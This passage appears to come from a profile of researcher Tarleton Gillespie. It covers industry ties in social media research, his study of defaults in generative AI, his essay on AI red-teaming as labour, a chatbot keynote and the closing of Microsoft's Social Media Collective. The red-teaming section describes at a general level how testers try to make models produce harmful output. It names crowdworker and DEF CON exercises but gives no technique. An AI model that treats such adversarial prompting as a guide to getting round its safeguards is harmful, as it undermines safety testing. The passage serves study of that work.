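The best recent evidence on the general problem comes from Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received their funding, or collaborated with their employees. They found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent of the 295 disclosed one. Six percent of authors had ties to Microsoft, compared with 14 percent for Meta.

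Articles with industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how platforms work. The authors say they cannot prove that company money caused this, but they describe how it could happen without anyone interfering in a study, if companies support researchers whose topics and methods suit them.

The study concerns the field as a whole, and the articles Microsoft Research lists for Gillespie appeared in other journals. Its main criticism, that researchers hide their ties, does not apply to him, since his publisher's page names his employer. He studies how platforms work, the area where Bak-Coleman and colleagues found the fewest ties. Their measure does not assess whether a paper is friendly to industry, so anyone who wrote a fierce attack on Facebook with Gillespie would still count as having a tie to Microsoft.

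However, the study exposes a gap in the SMC's defence. Academic freedom protects researchers from interference once they are hired, but the company still decides whom to hire and how long to pay for the group, which announced in 2026 that it was closing. Gillespie has also been involved in funding other researchers. In November 2023 he invited academics to apply for Microsoft Research awards for work on AI and society, and he was overseeing one of the themes.

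*Custodians of the Internet* is critical of the industry, but its longest case studies are about Facebook, Apple, YouTube and Tumblr, none of which belonged to Microsoft. Gillespie calls Microsoft's PhotoDNA an impressive and "undeniably noble" accomplishment before explaining its limits, and he remarks that giving it away was good public relations. He is also mildly critical of LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016. The book therefore shows that a Microsoft employee could criticise other technology companies freely, but it is much weaker evidence that he could have written a similar book about Microsoft.

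## Work on generative AI and his position in 2026

Gillespie's work on generative AI, which produces text, images or other media on request, relates more closely to his employer's products than his earlier work did, because Microsoft sells such tools to businesses and the public.

### What the tools left out

"Generative AI and the Politics of Visibility" appeared in *Big Data & Society* in May 2024, according to Microsoft Research. Gillespie studied what kinds of stories generative AI tools produce when the user leaves the details open. He gave three widely available tools prompts designed to bring out built-in assumptions about what is normal, and ran each prompt several times to see how much the answers varied. The tools mostly produced conventional identities and plots, and when the answers did vary, they often did so narrowly. To take an invented example, a tool might change a couple's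 names, jobs and home town each time but always write about a man and a woman.

Gillespie's standard of comparison was the diversity that marginalised groups have fought to win in publishing and broadcasting. His 2014 essay on algorithms had lacked a real point of comparison. Here he could use existing media that had already faced the same complaint, so he didn't need a perfectly unbiased storyteller.

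The study tests only what a tool does by default, and a user who asks for a story about two widowed grandmothers falling in love will probably get one. Defaults matter because many people will accept the first answer, but the study doesn't measure how many do. Repeating a prompt a few times is a poor way to detect rare outputs. If a tool put a same-sex couple in one story out of 20, a researcher who ran the prompt ten times would see no such couple about 60 percent of the time. So the method can support a claim that some people rarely appear, but not that they never do. Companies have since replaced the models of early 2024, in some cases several times, so the findings apply to the tools of that period.

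### Red-teaming as a job

Gillespie had tested the tools as a member of the public would, after their makers had finished adjusting them. Much of that adjustment depends on red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make an AI system produce harmful or wrong output. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) ask computer scientists and social scientists to study red-teaming as work that people do, not only as a method to improve. Ryland Shaw had joined Gillespie's group, the SMC, as a research assistant in 2023. He and Gillespie wrote the essay with Mary Gray, also of the SMC, and Jina Suh, a Microsoft researcher in Redmond. They posted it in December 2024 and have revised it since.

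The US military coined the term "red teaming" for assigning some of its own people to play the enemy in war games. The team was "red" because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Cybersecurity firms borrowed the idea for staged break-ins, and AI companies took it from them. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of models that posed a serious risk to security or public health to share their red-team results with the government. The order has since been rescinded.

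Companies also have commercial reasons to red-team their models. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a false statement by its customer service chatbot, and business customers want products that behave predictably. Gillespie and his colleagues suggest that the first company to "tame" its models could capture the market, which is close to the claim in *Custodians of the Internet* that moderation is part of what a platform sells. Some critics call red-teaming "security theater", a performance that reassures the public while companies release harmful technology anyway. Gillespie and his colleagues do not settle that dispute, and their concerns apply even if red-teaming works.

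### Whose idea of harm

A red team has to decide what counts as a bad answer before it can look for one. AI companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but they seldom explain how they define harm or why their staff are the right people to judge it. OpenAI described its method as "starting with an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusting from there, which is a sensible way to search but leaves open who forms the hypothesis.

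Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming to the early days of content moderation. Social media companies first had their own engineers and other employees judge posts, and these employees were not much like the users. They found some harms obvious and underestimated others, especially those facing women, racial and ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. An early rule of thumb for moderators was "Feel bad? Take it down". Red teams today work with nearly the same categories as the platforms did, such as hate speech, self-harm, terrorism and child abuse.

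This is the essay's best-supported concern, at least as a question. The essay can show that companies chose the categories privately, but it acknowledges that it cannot show which harms the red teams are missing, because outsiders have had little opportunity to study the teams.

### Who does the work

Companies get their red-teaming from several kinds of people, on very different terms:

- Employees usually have secure jobs and understand how the models work. They may not be able to refuse an assignment, though, and non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public.
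- Outside experts advise on particular risks. OpenAI recruited more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the departments that handle abuse on online services. Companies often reward such experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money.
- Crowdworkers do short tasks for pay. Anthropic enlisted several hundred for an early project, without special training, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". They also had to judge how harmful the answers were.
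- Volunteers take part in public events. More than 2,000 people attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, including novices and even some children.

Smaller companies that cannot afford their own team may buy the service from specialist firms. Ordinary users also help, for instance by clicking ChatGPT's "thumbs down" button and choosing a reason from a menu, but they cannot see what happens to the report. Crawford and Gillespie made much the same complaint about flags ten years earlier.

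Gillespie and his colleagues worry most about outsourcing. When a company passes work to a vendor, and the vendor splits it among people in several countries, it becomes hard to find out who did the work and harder to enforce labour protections for them. Public events that rely on volunteers can bring in perspectives that a company's staff lack, but asking people from marginalised groups to spend their free time explaining their marginalisation to a wealthy company can become exploitative. Gillespie and his colleagues do not recommend a particular arrangement. Paying the volunteers as experts would seem an obvious place to start, though it would not give them any power over how the company uses their findings.

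### What it costs the workers

A red-teamer may have to imagine being a sex trafficker or a racist harasser, plan what that person would ask the model for, and then read the answer closely enough to judge how useful it would be. Others pose as vulnerable users, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. One red-teamer said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Microsoft's public guide to red-teaming describes the work as "mentally taxing".

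Moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from the material they reviewed, and some have sued their employers. Gillespie and colleagues expect red-teamers to face similar dangers from repeated exposure. They also expect taking part to put red-teamers at risk of "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. They compare this to the way undercover police officers can lose their sense of who they are.

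The evidence here is thin, as they acknowledge. They cite one study, from research they describe as their own, that compared red-teamers with moderators and data labellers and found similar psychological challenges. They give no figure for how many red-teamers become ill. Their argument for precaution is still reasonable, because the harm to moderators was serious and companies were slow to respond.

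Gillespie and colleagues make mostly modest practical suggestions: content warnings, breaks, a choice of topics, and above all contact with other people who do the same job. They also explain that workers may not use an employer's counselling service because they fear for their jobs, have no time under performance targets, or feel ashamed to ask. When nobody visited the on-call therapists at a red-teaming event, its organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may have needed help and not sought it, which is fair, though the lack of visits isn't evidence of harm either.

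### How far the comparison with moderation holds

The comparison works well for the early history. In both cases, users and journalists complained, companies improvised a response in private, and contractors ended up doing part of the work. The comparison works less well in other respects.

A red-teamer's discovery can lead a developer to retrain the model and change millions of future answers, whereas a moderator usually decides about one post. The red-teaming workforce therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of users, as Facebook's moderation workforce did, but each judgement about what is harmful affects much more content.

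Moderation also harmed identifiable people, such as the women whose breastfeeding photographs Facebook deleted, and they could find each other and protest. When a model has learned not to give an answer, no one has lost something of their own. Users do notice some refusals, and ChatGPT's feedback menu has an option for them, but it is harder to protest when the model gives bland answers on a topic without refusing. If anything, this makes the essay's question about values more pressing, because the kind of pressure that eventually changed Facebook's rule may never build up.

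The parallel between red-teaming and content moderation is weaker on secrecy than Gillespie and his colleagues suggest. Much of what they know about red-teaming comes from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft published within a few years of starting the work. Facebook was already 13 years old when the *Guardian* published its instructions to moderators. But company documents are selective, and Gillespie and his colleagues warn that American politics may discourage firms from publishing even these.

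The comparison fits worst where red-teaming is about what a model can do rather than what it ought to say. Specialists can test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, but people disagree about whether a joke is hateful. The authors complain that plenty of red-teaming is "more concerned with ungrounded, existential risks" than with present harms. They offer no argument that those risks are ungrounded, which is odd in an essay about who gets to decide what counts as harm.

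Gillespie and his colleagues also say it is "wrong" to think that automation will make this labour temporary. They cite AI safety researchers who say the "human element" will always be necessary, but those researchers are on Microsoft's own AI red team and so have some stake in the answer. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university, reported in July 2026 that AI models were taking over more of the work of keeping disturbing material out of feeds and chatbots, and that many of the people who had helped train them looked set to lose their jobs. Some human work may well remain, but for those workers it will have been temporary. Gillespie and his colleagues' fallback argument is that people are doing the job now and deserve protection whatever happens later, which holds even if the RMIT report is right. They do not discuss who would look after workers who are laid off,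 though moderators' symptoms can last long after they leave.

They mainly propose a coordinated network of scholars who study red-teaming. They suspect that research on moderation would have had more influence if the researchers had organised this way. They may be right, but the obstacle they describe is access, which a network would still have to request from the companies.

The four authors, all Microsoft researchers, were better placed than most to see this hidden work from the inside, since their own employer carries it out. They state, however, that the essay is not based on any particular empirical study or on information internal to Microsoft. This protects them from the suspicion that they are passing on the company's view, and probably made the essay easier to publish. It also means that they relied on roughly what an outsider could have read.

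### Why a chatbot?

Gillespie has also asked why generative AI reached the public as something to chat with. He addressed this in a keynote, "Question. Answer. Repeat.", at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The university's announcement, *Tarleton Gillespie Keynote Talk*, gives the date as 30 September but no year.

According to the abstract, delivering the technology as a chatbot may be its "original sin", or one of them. Gillespie traces the chatbot to two sets of ancestors. The first is tools for questioning a large body of information, such as expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's advice) and above all search engines. The second is artificial characters that people become attached to, including puppets, fictional heroes and game avatars. He adds celebrities, whose public personas are partly manufactured too. Media scholars call such one-sided attachments parasocial.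 A chatbot combines both sets. The user questions a huge collection of data and seems to get a reply from somebody, while the company that profits from the exchange stays out of view.

This resembles his argument about "platform", a word that also made a company's role look smaller. He calls the chat format "in one sense accidental, and in another a nearly foregone conclusion". The second half is believable because search engines had accustomed people to typing a question and getting an answer. But a search engine lists other people's pages and doesn't usually have a persona, so this history explains the question box better than the personality. It also doesn't show whether people would trust a different design less, which would take an experiment to find out.

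On the same day he held a lunch seminar for graduate students about the "uneasy relationships" of researchers who study the technology industry. He planned to share an article he was working on, so he was evidently studying how to do such research from inside or near a company, as well as doing it in his own job.

### The end of the Social Media Collective

In July 2025, Gillespie advertised a job for a principal researcher at the lab. The SMC had been hoping to grow, and it called the opening "huge news" because it had not expanded its permanent staff in more than a decade. It later advertised a postdoctoral position starting in July 2026 and internships for that summer.

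Gray announced in *Status Update* on 23 June 2026 that she would leave Microsoft Research on 1 July. She was starting a project to help community organisations, such as groups of care workers and patient advocates, control how AI systems use their data. She remained affiliated with the company as a senior fellow of its AI Economy Institute.

Soon afterwards the Social Media Collective announced "with both celebration and sadness" that it was closing. In the opening lines of the announcement, the group dated itself to 2008 and described itself as a team of "critical, humanistic social sciences", but did not give a reason for the closure or mention Gillespie. Gray's departure would have left two of the three senior researchers, Gillespie and Nancy Baym, but neither Gray in her post nor the group in those lines connected her departure to the closure. On 2 December 2026 the closing announcement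 was still the latest post from the group's own account.

Gillespie's position is less clear than the group's. On 6 August 2026, his Microsoft Research profile still listed him as a senior principal researcher in New England and an affiliated professor at Cornell. The Wisconsin announcement gives the same titles and places the Cornell post in the departments of Communication and Information Science, but it doesn't include a year, so it can't be used to establish when he held these positions.

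The profile may be out of date. It still described him as part of the SMC, and its list of publications stopped at May 2024, so it left out the red-teaming essay. The SMC's membership page was no more reliable. On 27 July, nearly four weeks after Gray's leaving date, it still listed her as a core member alongside Baym and Gillespie.

Gillespie's last documented position is the one on his August 2026 profile. The evidence above does not show that he has left Microsoft, since a company can close a research group and keep its members. Gray announced a departure, but there is no record of Gillespie announcing one.
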